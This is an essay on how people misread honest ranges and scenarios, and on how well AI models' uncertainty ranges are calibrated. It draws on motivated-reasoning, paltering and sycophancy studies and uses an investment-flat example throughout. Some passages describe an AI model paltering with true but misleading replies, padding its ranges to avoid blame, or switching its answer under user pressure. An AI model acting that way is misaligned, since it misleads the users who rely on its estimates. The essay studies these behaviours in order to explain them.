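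Senders earned more when the guess was high in some games and when it was low in others, which gives a careful reader a way to work out the answer. Suppose a sender who wants a low guess sends "1, 2 or 3". A sender who saw a 1 would have done best to say so, and one who saw a 2 would have had no reason to mention 3, so the number is probably 3. In general, the sceptical reading is the number in the message that the sender would least like the reader to guess. This reading was usually right, since senders who wanted a low guess listed the true number as the highest possibility about 71% of the time.

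If the number is an intelligence rank, the sceptical reading is unpleasant when the sender wants a low guess, because it is the worst rank in the message, and flattering when the sender wants a high guess, because it is the best. Hagenbach and Saucet measured scepticism from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the guess was at the sceptical end of the message. They analysed 1,605 rounds played by 200 readers, after excluding some readers for technical failures or for often guessing numbers that the message ruled out. Including the latter group did not affect the main results.

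| Sceptical reading | Scepticism when the rank meant nothing | Scepticism when it was the reader's test rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst rank in the message | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 |
| Best rank in the message | 0.64 | 0.69 | +0.05 (not significant) |

Readers were clearly less sceptical when scepticism meant accepting a low rank on the test. The gap in scepticism was 0.12 after Hagenbach and Saucet controlled for test scores and the round of play, and 0.16 after they also controlled for demographics. Yet readers almost never ignored the message, and when it gave more than one number, 99.5% of their guesses lay between the lowest and highest. This fits Kunda's view that people believe what they want only as far as the evidence allows.

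The table can be restated as position scores, where 1 is the end of the range that gives the reader the best rank. When the sceptical reading was unpleasant, the average score was 0.42 for meaningless ranks and 0.53 for test ranks. When it was pleasant, the scores were 0.64 and 0.69. In both cases, people guessed closer to the good end when the rank was about them. A shift of 0.11 within the assistant's range for the flat would be about 1.3 percentage points, enough to move an estimate from 3% to 4.3%, past the 4% threshold for buying.

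Scepticism may not have risen significantly when the sceptical reading was pleasant because, as Hagenbach and Saucet suggest, readers in the neutral version were already about as sceptical as they could manage. The estimate for pleasant readings is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.05, so the data are compatible with a rise as large as the 0.11 drop in the unpleasant games. The two shifts differ in size by about 0.06, and the reported standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 0.06 around that difference. The experiment is therefore good evidence that readers lean towards the better ranks, but weak evidence that they lean only to escape bad news.

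Leaning toward the end they liked cost readers money. In the games with an unpleasant sceptical reading, the average guess earned €1.19 less than the sceptical one when the rank meant nothing, and €1.35 less when the rank came from the test. The most a reader could earn in a round was €5. A buyer could lose much more on a flat, though the loss would come later and be harder to trace to a misread range.

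### Wish or prior?

Randomly assigning what the number meant did not completely remove the influence of priors. Readers shown a test rank had just taken the test and had some idea of how well they had done, whereas readers shown a meaningless rank had no basis for guessing it. Someone who believes they did well has a reason to doubt a message that implies they came last.

Right after the test, Hagenbach and Saucet asked everyone how likely they were to be in each fifth of a larger group. Readers who rated themselves highly were less sceptical when scepticism implied a low rank and more sceptical when it implied a high one. This could mean that they relied on their priors, or that people who think well of themselves care more about keeping that opinion. If priors were responsible, the pattern should be stronger among people who were surer of their self-assessment, but Hagenbach and Saucet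 found no sign of this.

A later version of the paper repeats the main comparison without the most confident readers, using several definitions of confidence, such as thinking that one was most likely in the top fifth, or in either of the top two fifths. Readers were still less sceptical when being sceptical was unpleasant. The effect therefore does not depend on very confident people defending their opinion of themselves.

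A reader with a moderate prior, who expects to come third out of five, has good reason to resist a message that points to fifth place. But the same reader should also resist a message that points to first place, and readers were no less sceptical of pleasant readings than they were in the neutral games. Moderate priors therefore explain only half of the pattern, and the exclusions make it less likely that high priors explain the rest. The wish to rank high is a better explanation, although measuring each reader's prior about their rank in every round would provide more convincing evidence.

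Thaler's method for political news does this more directly, because it defines each message relative to the participant's own median estimate. *Gender Differences in Motivated Reasoning* (2020) applies the method to people's beliefs about their own performance. Men put more trust than women in messages saying they had done better than they thought. Because good news is relative to each person's own estimate, a higher starting estimate does not by itself explain men's greater trust. But like the earlier experiment, this one measured how much people trusted a message, not where they settled within a range.

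Hagenbach and Saucet's data also give clues about how a wish takes effect. They counted how far each reader followed the chain of reasoning that rules out one number after another. When the sceptical reading was the worst rank, 54% of readers of meaningless ranks reached the seventh step at least once, compared with 19% of readers of test ranks. Messages about meaningless ranks were slightly longer, which allowed more steps and may explain some of the gap. Readers of test ranks may also have stopped when they reached a number they found acceptable.

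The published version (2025) proposes two models that could explain the result. In one, readers make the full sceptical inference and then shift their beliefs toward what they want to be true, much as in Rigoli's two-stage account. In the other, what they want to be true determines how many steps of reasoning they take. Under this second model, a buyer might check that 6% is inside the assistant's range, feel satisfied, and never ask how likely the values above 6% are. Prompting that buyer to think further could help, but under the first model the buyer would already know that 6% was optimistic.

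The same readers were less sceptical of messages that implied rank 4 or 5 than of those that implied rank 2 or 3. Hagenbach and Saucet infer from this that people resist more threatening conclusions more strongly. But the messages implying rank 4 or 5 were often longer, and people were less likely to reach the sceptical reading of a long message even when the ranks meant nothing. A low rank also conflicts more with a high opinion of oneself, so this comparison is weaker evidence of motive than the one based on random assignment.

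### When the source has nothing to hide

The senders in this game gained from misleading readers, so the game is more like dealing with an estate agent than with an honest assistant. If an agent says only that similar flats return "between 4% and 8%", a careful buyer may wonder why the agent was not more precise, and settle on 4%. The assistant gives a range of −3% to 9% because it does not know the return more exactly. A user who read this range as sceptically as the agent's would settle on −3%, far below the central estimate of 3%.

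A guess that is biased in the game can therefore be accurate for an honest range. When the sceptical reading was unpleasant, readers of test ranks had an average position score of 0.53, close to the middle of the message, which was too favourable because the evidence pointed to the unfavourable end. If the messages had been honest ranges with a symmetrical distribution, 0.53 would have been almost exactly right. The direction in which a personal stake moved people's guesses carries over to an assistant, but the game cannot show how far above the centre of an honest range a hopeful reader would settle.

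The game and an honest assistant also leave room for wishful thinking in different ways. Hagenbach and Saucet suggest that readers in the game may have told themselves that the sender had made a mistake, since some senders did behave oddly. Users of an honest assistant don't have that excuse, but they have to guess the shape of the distribution. Readers in the game could largely avoid that guess by thinking about the sender's interests. It is not obvious which situation leaves more room for wishful thinking. Users may also suspect that an assistant is flattering them, and then some of the scepticism they would apply to an estate agent is reasonable.

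### How much room does width give?

Thaler offers a model of motivated reasoning that makes it possible to work out how a lean should depend on the width of a range. In this model, a wish acts like an extra piece of evidence in favour of welcome values. Suppose that a reader accepts the assistant's distribution for the return x, and that the appeal of a return rises steadily with x. The reader's belief is then proportional to

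(assistant's distribution) × exp(kx)

where k is the strength of the wish. If the assistant's distribution is normal with centre c and variance r², completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same variance and

mean = c + k × r²

The lean is proportional to the variance, so doubling the width of the range quadruples the lean. Suppose a buyer has k = 0.15, which means that, relative to the assistant's information, the buyer overstates the odds of each return against a return one percentage point lower by about 16%. The range of −3% to 9% has a variance of about 13.3, so the buyer's estimate rises by 2 points to 5%. With the range of 1% to 5%, the variance is about 1.5 and the estimate rises only to 3.2%. The position score falls from 0.67 to 0.56, and the buyer no longer buys the flat.

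This buyer leans further when the range is wider even without a prior belief, whereas readers with no wish fall back on what they already believed. But the square relationship follows from the model's assumptions, and the experiments on ranges described here did not vary width and wishes together. Research cited by Van der Bles and colleagues also suggests that motivated reasoning may lead people to see uncertain information as more variable than it is. A buyer who disliked the narrow range might decide that the assistant could not be that sure, and treat the range as wider.

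Thaler also derives that wishful readers' own ranges will contain the true value less often than they claim. The wish moves the buyer's whole distribution upwards without widening it, so after the assistant's wide answer the buyer would state a 90% range of −1% to 11%. If the assistant is well calibrated, the true return will fall inside that range only about 85% of the time. A wish twice as strong would move the range to 1% to 13% and lower its coverage to about 71%. On a question where the same person had no preference, coverage would stay at 90%. This result depends on the bell-shaped distribution and the steadily rising wish. Thaler notes that when a quantity has only two possible values, a wishful reader may instead state a range that is too wide.

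## How can a truthful range or list of scenarios mislead?

Every message in the game about ranks contained the true number, yet readers often guessed wrong. People infer more from a true statement than its literal content, and some of these inferences are false. This can happen to readers who have no preference about the answer, and readers who hope for a particular answer have more freedom to infer it. The experiments below used climate forecasts, a used-car sale, boxes of coloured balls and similar tasks to study how people give and receive information that is true but vague, and none of them involved AI assistants.

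### What two endpoints leave out

Readers have to guess how probability is distributed within a range, and the flat's chance of beating the other investment depends heavily on that distribution. Suppose the user knows that the assistant's range of −3% to 9% leaves a 5% chance of a return below it and a 5% chance of one above it. The flat could still have about a 5% chance of beating the other investment, if almost all of the remaining 90% lay just below the 4% threshold, or about a 95% chance, if almost all of it lay just above.

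Even a sensible guess about the shape can be badly wrong. Suppose the local council is about to vote on a rent cap, and the assistant thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. The flat would return about −1% with a cap and about 7% without one, each with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The 90% range is still −3% to 9%, and the average is still 3%. But the chance of a return between 2% and 4% is about 3%, compared with 22% under a single normal curve. A user who assumes a normal curve would plan for a return near 3%, which is very unlikely, and would not know that waiting for the vote would settle most of the uncertainty.

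### Two ways to read width

A forecast that tomorrow's temperature in Oslo will be between −35°C and 35°C is almost certain to be right, but useless to someone packing for a trip there. *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain* (Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, 2019) gives this example and reports six experiments on how people connect the width of a range with certainty.

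In the first five studies, 923 students and online workers read forecasts of temperature and sea level from invented teams of climate scientists. One team might predict a temperature rise of 1.1 to 6.4°C and another a rise of 2.2 to 5.4°C. The first range contains all of the second, so it is at least as likely to be correct. When asked which forecast conveyed more certainty, most participants chose the narrow one. When asked which was more likely or more certain to be correct, only about 40% chose the wide one, and about 25% chose the narrow one.

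Participants also thought the team with the narrow range had more expertise. Some participants were told that the forecasts covered different countries or regions, which would give a knowledgeable forecaster a reason to use a wide range. Telling them this made no detectable difference to their choices.

In the sixth experiment, Løhre and colleagues explained to 105 students in Oslo that a wide range can be associated with uncertainty about the outcome or with a better chance of being correct. The students found the first idea slightly more intuitive, by an average of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale. Students who were better with numbers tended to find both ideas intuitive.

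A user who takes precision as a sign of expertise may trust a narrow range more than a wide one. The user can reasonably infer that a calibrated forecaster who gives a wide range knows less, but not that a narrow range is more likely to be right. Suppose an estate agent tells the user that the flat will return "between 4% and 6%". On the assistant's information, the true return has about a 19% chance of falling in the agent's range and a 90% chance of falling in the assistant's wider one.

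Other users may conclude from a wide range that the assistant has no idea, and go back to the figure they were hoping for. But even a wide range can show that this figure is unlikely. A user who hopes for 10% should learn from the assistant's distribution that the chance of doing at least that well is only about 3%.

Part of the problem comes from giving a range without its probability, as these experiments did. Løhre and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Teigen and others in which most people judged a wide range with a 90% probability to be more certain than a narrow range with a 50% probability.

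### Scenarios without probabilities

An assistant could describe two scenarios for the rent cap instead of giving a range. But if it doesn't say how likely each scenario is, users have to decide how much weight to give each one. Research suggests that people's probability estimates are biased towards an equal share for each possibility they have in mind, a tendency known as partition dependence.

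Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) showed in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* that the wording of a question can change which possibilities people consider. Asking for the probability that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week suggests two possibilities, which moves answers towards one half. Asking for the probability that the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven, which moves answers towards one seventh.

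The same thing happened when people had some relevant information. In one study, participants read part of a recommendation letter and judged a job candidate's chance of success. The median answer was 40% when the wording suggested that the candidate would either succeed or not, and 23% when it brought to mind the whole field of candidates. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated this and three other studies with 603 Americans and found mostly the same effects, but weaker. In an assessment of the replication, *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, Espinosa (2025) counts seven effects in the original direction but smaller, and two that could not be distinguished from zero.

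The evidence that wording affects decisions is weaker. In the original experiment, 23% of participants chose a risky bet when the wording suggested two possibilities, compared with 11% when it suggested more, but Ding and Feldman's replication found no consistent support for this result. A list of scenarios may therefore change what buyers say about probabilities more than whether they buy.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people start by giving each listed event an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. One simple way to write this for a list of n events is

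judged probability = a × (1/n) + (1 − a) × believed probability

where a is 0 for someone who adjusts fully and 1 for someone who does not adjust at all. In five studies, they found the bias for both separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

Suppose the assistant describes four scenarios for the flat and gives the return in each, but not the probabilities.

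| Scenario | Return | Assistant's probability | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods without a tenant | −2% | 25% | 25% |
| Steady letting | 3% | 50% | 25% |
| Rents rise across the town | 7% | 12.5% | 25% |
| A new railway station opens nearby | 9% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Average return | | 3.0% | 4.25% |

A user who weights the scenarios equally expects 4.25% and buys the flat, although every statement in the list is true and the user may have no wish to buy. If the assistant had combined the last two scenarios into one, in which the area becomes more popular and the flat returns 8%, equal weights would give 3% and the user would leave the money where it is. With a milder drift, where a is 0.5, the list of four raises the estimate to about 3.6%, and a has to exceed 0.8 before the user buys. But a user at 3.6% needs only a little wishful thinking to reach 4%.

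People may also report even probabilities because they do not want to commit themselves. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) models this as a compromise between staying close to one's real belief and remaining noncommittal. If q is the believed probability of each event and p the reported one, the person can be thought of as choosing p to minimise

sum of p × ln(p / q) + λ × sum of p × ln(p)

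The first term grows as the report departs from the belief, and the second is lowest when all the probabilities are equal. The solution makes each reported probability p proportional to the believed probability q raised to the power 1 / (1 + λ). With λ = 1, the user in the example would report probabilities that imply an average return of about 3.5%, even if they believed 3%. The probabilities people state in experiments may therefore be more even than their beliefs.

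People's probability estimates can depend on how a question divides up the possibilities, even when they answer with ranges. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies that found this effect when participants gave a lower and an upper probability. The participants could have expressed their ignorance this way without giving each possibility an equal probability.

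### Describing an outcome in parts

The amount of detail in a scenario can also affect how likely it seems. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people judge the probability of descriptions, not of the events themselves. In their theory, the judged probability of A rather than B is

support for A / (support for A + support for B)

where support is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each description. Listing the ways in which A could happen, known as unpacking, tends to raise its support even when the list adds nothing new. Unpacking B lowers the judged probability of A for the same reason.

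Experience does not reliably prevent this. In an experiment described in *Auditor Probability Judgments*, experienced staff at large international accounting firms judged how likely various explanations were for an audit client's case. The perceived likelihood of one explanation more than doubled when it was split into four that were together equivalent to it.

Users can prompt the unpacking themselves through the questions they ask an assistant. A buyer who likes the top of the range may ask how the flat could return 9%, and the assistant may truthfully mention rising rents, the new station, a tenant who stays for years and low repair costs. If the buyer's support was 39 for beating the 4% threshold and 61 for falling short, and this answer raised the first figure by half, the judged probability of beating the threshold would rise from 39% to about 49%, even though the buyer has learned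 little about how likely any of these things are. Asking how the flat could lose money would push the estimate the other way, but a hopeful buyer is less likely to ask that.

### The dispute over emissions scenarios

Climate researchers have argued for more than two decades about whether to publish scenarios without probabilities. In 2000, the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* presented 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions, based on different assumptions about population, economic growth and technology. It described all of them as equally valid and gave no probabilities. The following year, the IPCC used these scenarios and several climate models to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100.

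Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers needed to know how likely the higher temperatures were. He argued that if the experts did not estimate the probabilities, users would guess them with less knowledge. Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper gave the emissions scenarios equal weight in a *Science* paper the same year and obtained a 90% range of 1.7 to 4.9°C. They chose equal weights deliberately, but this made the result depend partly on how many scenarios of each kind the IPCC had included.

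Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied to Schneider in *Nature*. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements, and nobody can rerun a society's history. Assigning probabilities to the scenarios would therefore make expert opinion look more scientific than it is. Another argument for leaving probabilities out is that future emissions depend on what governments decide. A government told that high emissions are 70% likely is partly being given a prediction of its own decisions, and it may treat those decisions as something it can't control.

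Later events gave some support to Schneider's view of how people would use the scenarios. A newer set included RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions. In *Nature* in 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained that many people described it as "business as usual", as if it were the most likely result of doing nothing more about climate change, although it was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. Later that year, in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended its use, arguing that it closely matched total emissions up to then and remained useful for studying the period up to 2050.

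Many users of RCP8.5 focused on that one scenario, and without published probabilities it was hard to show that they were wrong. The scenario assumed no new climate policy, so "business as usual" seemed a natural label, and their focus on it is not clear evidence of wishful thinking. In its 2021 report, the IPCC still did not assign probabilities to its scenarios, but it noted that very high emissions were now considered unlikely because of changes in the energy sector.

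Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection is weaker for the flat, because an assistant can use the records of many similar flats to estimate how often they stand empty, and the user's decisions do not determine whether a railway station opens. The objection is stronger when a user asks about something they control, such as how well a business will do if they work hard at it.

### Vagueness that serves the speaker

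The speakers so far had no reason to mislead anyone, but vague statements are also useful to people who want to persuade without lying. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) studied this with 500 senders and 500 receivers. Each sender saw the chance of drawing a red ball from a box and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then estimated the chance. Some senders could earn more if the estimate was accurate, others if it was high, and others if it was low.

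Half of the senders chose between an exact number and a phrase such as "it is probable". When they wanted the receiver to be accurate, they chose the phrase only 14% of the time. Wanting a high or low estimate made them 25 percentage points more likely to choose it. The other senders chose between a number and a range ten points wide, which is closer to what an AI assistant might give. They chose the range 22% of the time when they wanted accuracy, 51% when they wanted a high estimate and 54% when they wanted a low one.

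Thaler and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability. If the true chance is 57%, a sender who says "60%" is lying, but one who says "between 55 and 65 percent" is telling the truth while still raising the receiver's estimate. Among senders who could use words, 28% of responses combined a slanted phrase with a roughly accurate number, while 2% combined a roughly accurate phrase with a slanted number. Senders also preferred vague messages more often when the truth was bad for them. Senders who scored higher on a short numeracy test were more likely to switch to words when they had something to gain.

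Vague messages from these senders misled people. When senders wanted a high or low estimate, receivers were off by an average of 12.9 percentage points after a number and 26.1 after a phrase, and errors after a range fell in between. When senders wanted accuracy, the errors were 2.5 points after a number and 8.7 after a phrase, so imprecision alone caused some of the error. Telling receivers what the sender stood to gain made little difference.

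A similar pattern appeared in a second experiment, in which 145 social scientists described the results of real studies to 66 government policymakers. Researchers chose words 13% of the time when they wanted the policymaker to be accurate, and 29 percentage points more often when they had an incentive to make the effect seem large. Policymakers paired with researchers who had this incentive estimated effects that were 22% larger. The experiment does not show how often researchers face such incentives in their normal work.

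Paltering means choosing true statements to create a false impression. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, distinguish it from lying and from staying silent while someone holds a false belief. In one of their experiments, 550 people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Some participants could admit the problems or lie, while others could admit them or palter by replying that the car drove smoothly and had started without trouble in freezing weather the week before. 55% of those who could lie chose to mislead the buyer, compared with 71% of those who could palter, even though paltering gave them a smaller chance of making the sale.

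People who palter tend to judge themselves more kindly than others judge them. In a survey of 184 executives, 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, and 21% said they told outright lies. Rogers and colleagues also found that people who discovered they had been misled this way judged paltering about as harshly as lying. Participants thought paltering was worse in reply to a direct question than unprompted.

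This last result is relevant to AI assistants because users usually ask them direct questions. Suppose the user asks whether the flat is likely to beat a 4% return. If the assistant's information implies a 39% chance, it could still reply that flats like this can return as much as 9%. The reply is true, but it avoids the question and gives the wrong impression. It is unclear whether a language model can intend to mislead, but the user can end up with the same false belief either way. Powell, Bian and Markman (2020), in *When intents to educate can misinform*, describe "inadvertent paltering", in which a speaker who means to inform people misleads them with true statements by breaking the norms of communication.

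### Hedging to avoid blame

Two assistants can give the same wide range for different reasons. One may be reporting its actual uncertainty, while the other may be widening its answer so that nobody can say it was wrong. A model could learn to do this without any concern for its reputation if the people rating its answers during training penalized clear errors more than vagueness.

A range can mislead when it is wider than the assistant's information supports. Suppose the information supports a 90% range of −3% to 9%, but the assistant says "between −6% and 12%" and still calls it a 90% range. The true return will fall inside that range almost 99% of the time. A user who takes the 90% at face value and imagines a normal curve will put the chance of a return above 9% at about 14%, when it is really 5%. The wider range therefore makes the outcome the user hopes for look almost three times as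 likely as it is. It does the same for a return below −3%, but a hopeful user may not think much about that.

Over many questions, padded ranges contain the truth more often than their stated probability implies, and researchers can use scoring rules that penalise unnecessary width. In the tests of numerical forecasting and rough estimation described earlier, the models' ranges contained the truth less often than they should have. Padding may therefore be less of a concern when an assistant gives an explicit range with a probability than when it says that returns "can vary widely depending on many factors". No outcome could prove that sentence wrong, and the assistant could say it equally well about a flat it knows a lot about or one it knows nothing about.

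### When only a wide range is honest

Giving a narrower range to discourage selective reading would mislead careful users who would have read the original range correctly. If the assistant's information supports only the wider range, "between 1% and 5%" has about a 42% chance of containing the true return, and calling it a 90% range would be false. The narrower range would also hide the risk of losing money. On the assistant's information, the chance of a negative return is about 21%, but a user who trusted the narrower range and assumed a normal curve would think it was under 1%.

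The assistant could honestly give the narrower range if it lowered the probability to match and said that the return has about a 42% chance of being between 1% and 5%. Løhre and colleagues doubt that a narrow range with a low probability is much better for readers than a wide one with a high probability. They suggest giving both, although this makes the message more complicated. Both ranges describe the same distribution, so the assistant can give either without claiming more knowledge than it has.

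## How good are assistants' ranges, and do they hold under pressure?

The flat example assumes a well-calibrated assistant. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, real models were far from well calibrated, mostly because their ranges were too narrow. Unlike most of the evidence so far, these tests examined AI models directly, but they didn't measure how users read the models' answers.

### Stated and actual coverage

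Qin and Andriushchenko gave 11 models 1,000 questions about figures that would appear in the news between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's shortfall in silver supply. The models could search older news articles before answering. *LLMs are Overconfident* used rough estimation problems, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with answers to the nearest power of ten. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked about population statistics, such as the percentage of people in Germany who are extremely conscientious. Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, had models analyse simulated data and estimate how much one variable affected another. *Predictive Credit* (2026) covers forecasts of experimental results.

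| Study | Stated probability | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1%, depending on the model |
| *LLMs are Overconfident* | 99% | about 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | 95% | 9% to 44%, depending on the model and settings |
| Leban and colleagues | 95% | 39% across 12 models |
| *Predictive Credit* | 80% | 46% to 54%, depending on the information given |

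The rows can't be used to rank the models because their questions differ too much. Newer and larger models tend to do better within a family, but their ranges still contain the truth less often than they should. In Leban and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Astra's 95% ranges contained the truth 46% of the time.

A range can miss the true value because it is too narrow or because its centre is wrong. In Leban and colleagues' tests, 72% of the ranges that missed were well centred but too narrow, and the typical one needed to be 2.7 times as wide to include the true value. With noisier data, more of the misses came from a bad central estimate. Hobor and colleagues found a bad centre on American health statistics, where the models' median estimate was 18% and the true median was about 40%. Widening a range helps with both problems, but a reader who relies on the middle of a badly centred range will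 still be wrong.

Suppose the assistant calls −3% to 9% a 90% range, but its 90% ranges contain the truth only 75% of the time, about as often as GPT-5.4's did in Qin and Andriushchenko's test. If the range is centred correctly and the distribution is normal, the correct 90% range would be about −5.6% to 11.6%. The chance of losing money on the flat would then be about 28%, rather than the 21% implied by the original range. The top of the range would also be higher, so a hopeful buyer could pick out a higher figure. Correcting an overconfident assistant could therefore make selective reading easier, even though the corrected answer is more accurate.

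Users can get somewhat better ranges by specifying a probability level. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for a range without naming a level, coverage fell from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A user who simply asks what a flat will return doesn't name a level either.

Asking for more certainty does not always help. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the truth 63% of the time when the stated level was 90%, and 64% when it was 99%. The paper's proposed explanation is a "perception tunnel": each time a model answers, it draws on only a slice of the distribution it could infer from its information. If that slice holds a share β of the probability, then

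actual coverage = β × stated coverage

With β = 0.65, a 90% range would contain the truth about 59% of the time and a 99% range about 64%. On this theory, the slice moves from one answer to the next, so a user could ask the same question many times and build a wider range from the spread of the lower and upper ends. The experiments used small, older models. Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer models do widen their ranges when asked for a higher confidence level, though not by enough.

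More reasoning doesn't reliably improve coverage. When Qin and Andriushchenko increased the models' reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% to 73%, while GPT-5.1's barely changed. Hobor and colleagues found that extra effort widened ranges without improving coverage overall. In one set of forecasts in *Predictive Credit*, ranges widened from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points, but coverage rose only from 59% to 61%. So a wide range doesn't guarantee that an assistant has allowed for everything it doesn't know.

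Models adjust their ranges to some extent. All 11 models in Qin and Andriushchenko's test gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the truth. But *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak relationship between accuracy and confidence in six leading models of the time. A user comparing two flats should therefore not rely much on one range being wider than the other.

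Developers can correct the ranges afterwards with a method called conformal prediction. Hobor and colleagues set aside 30% of the questions, compared the models' answers with the truth, and measured each error as a multiple of the range's width. They then chose a multiple q large enough to cover about 95% of those errors, and replaced each remaining range with

best guess ± q × original width

If q were 0.7, the range for the flat would become 3% plus or minus 8.4 points, or −5.4% to 11.4%. The method brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. It needs similar questions with known answers, which a developer may have but a person asking about one flat does not. It also guarantees coverage only on average, so ranges for unusual flats could still be too narrow.

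### Scoring a range

Because coverage alone would reward enormous ranges, both Qin and Andriushchenko and *LLMs are Overconfident* also use the interval score, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972. For a range with a stated coverage of 1 − a,

score = width + (2 / a) × distance by which the truth falls outside

Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, a is 0.1, so each point by which the range misses the truth adds 20 to the score. The range of −3% to 9% scores 12 if it contains the truth, while a padded range of −10% to 20% scores 30. If the flat returns 10%, the first range misses by one point and scores 12 + 20 = 32, slightly worse than the padded one. Padding improves the score only when the truth is far enough outside the narrower range, which seldom happens if that range is calibrated.

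The last column below gives the average score if the assistant's original distribution for the flat is correct.

| Stated 90% range | Score if the return is 3% | Score if the return is 10% | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 4 | 104 | 31 |
| −3% to 9% | 12 | 32 | 15 |
| −10% to 20% | 30 | 30 | 30 |

With the multiplier 2 / a, an assistant gets its best average score by giving the range it actually believes. Raising the upper end by a small amount always adds that amount to the width, but it reduces the penalty by 2 / a times as much whenever the true value lies above the range. These effects balance on average when the chance of a higher value is a / 2, which is 5% for a 90% range. The same argument applies to the lower end, so the best 90% range leaves a 5% chance of a miss on each side.

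The score depends on the units, so questions about millions of people would outweigh questions about percentages. Qin and Andriushchenko avoid this by taking logarithms first, though that would not work for quantities that can be negative, such as returns. GPT-5.1 scored better than GPT-5.4 on their version because its ranges were narrower, despite slightly lower coverage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fairly wide ranges that still missed about a third of the outcomes. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using the score as a reward in training, which would discourage needlessly wide ranges.

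### Do the words match the uncertainty?

Assistants often express uncertainty in words such as "probably" instead of numbers. These words can be poorly calibrated, so that answers described as probable are usually wrong. They can also be unfaithful, meaning that they don't match the model's own uncertainty, whether or not the answer is correct.

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured faithfulness by splitting each answer into separate claims. For each claim, another model rated how decisively it was worded, from 0 to 1. To estimate the first model's internal confidence, they generated 20 more answers to the same question and checked what share supported the claim. The score is then

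faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

If an assistant says without hedging that the flat will return 3%, the decisiveness is about 1. If only eight of 20 further answers agree, the confidence is 0.4 and the faithfulness score is also 0.4. More hedged wording, with a decisiveness of 0.6, would raise the score to 0.8.

The 16 models tested, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, largely failed to match their wording to their confidence. Telling them to express uncertainty helped only a little, and some methods for making confidence more accurate made it less faithful. Prompting the models to reflect on their own confidence worked better, improving faithfulness by up to 61%. These models are now old, and the measure does not easily apply to ranges. An assistant that answers "between −3% and 9%" 20 times out of 20 is perfectly consistent but not confident about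 the return.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, looked at calibration instead. They used people's ratings of hedging phrases to turn wording into a confidence score, then compared it with how often the answers were right. Most models, including GPT-5, were poorly calibrated by default. On a set of hard factual questions, GPT-5-mini's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 48 percentage points, and telling it to hedge when unsure cut the gap to 34. For another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, the same instruction reduced the gap only from 66 to 63 points.

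Models may have better information about their uncertainty than they express. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that probes, simple programs trained to read a model's internal activity, gave better calibrated confidence than the model's own statements. *LLMs are Overconfident* found something similar with GPT-4o-mini. At the 90% level, ranges built from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers before choosing one contained the truth 85% of the time, compared with 63% for the ranges it wrote out. But the probability-based ranges were so wide that their interval score at that level was worse.

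### "So 8% is realistic?"

After reading that the flat will return between −3% and 9%, a hopeful user may ask, "So 8% is realistic?" On the assistant's information, the chance of a return of 8% or more is about 9%, and a good reply would give that figure. If the assistant instead said yes because 8% is inside the range, or gave a new, higher range, it would be helping the user toward an overly optimistic estimate.

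Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, studied whether models give way more easily when they are unsure. They tested GPT-5.4 and six open models on multiple-choice questions about medical diagnosis, medical treatment, economics and business. To measure uncertainty, they asked each question 100 times, or 50 times for GPT-5.4, and recorded how often the model chose each of the ten options. They summarised the spread as entropy:

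H = −(sum over options of p × log₂ p)

Here p is the share of answers that went to a given option. If the model always picks the same option, H is 0. H is 1 bit if the model splits its answers evenly between two options, and 2 bits if it splits them evenly among four.

They then started a new conversation with only four of the options, including the correct one. After the model chose, they suggested a fifth option, which was always wrong, and asked the model to decide between that and its original answer. The switch rate is the share of cases in which the model took the suggestion.

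| Subject | Average switch rate when certain (H = 0) | When uncertain (H above 0) | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 10.6 |
| Treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 10.6 |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 27.5 |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.7 |

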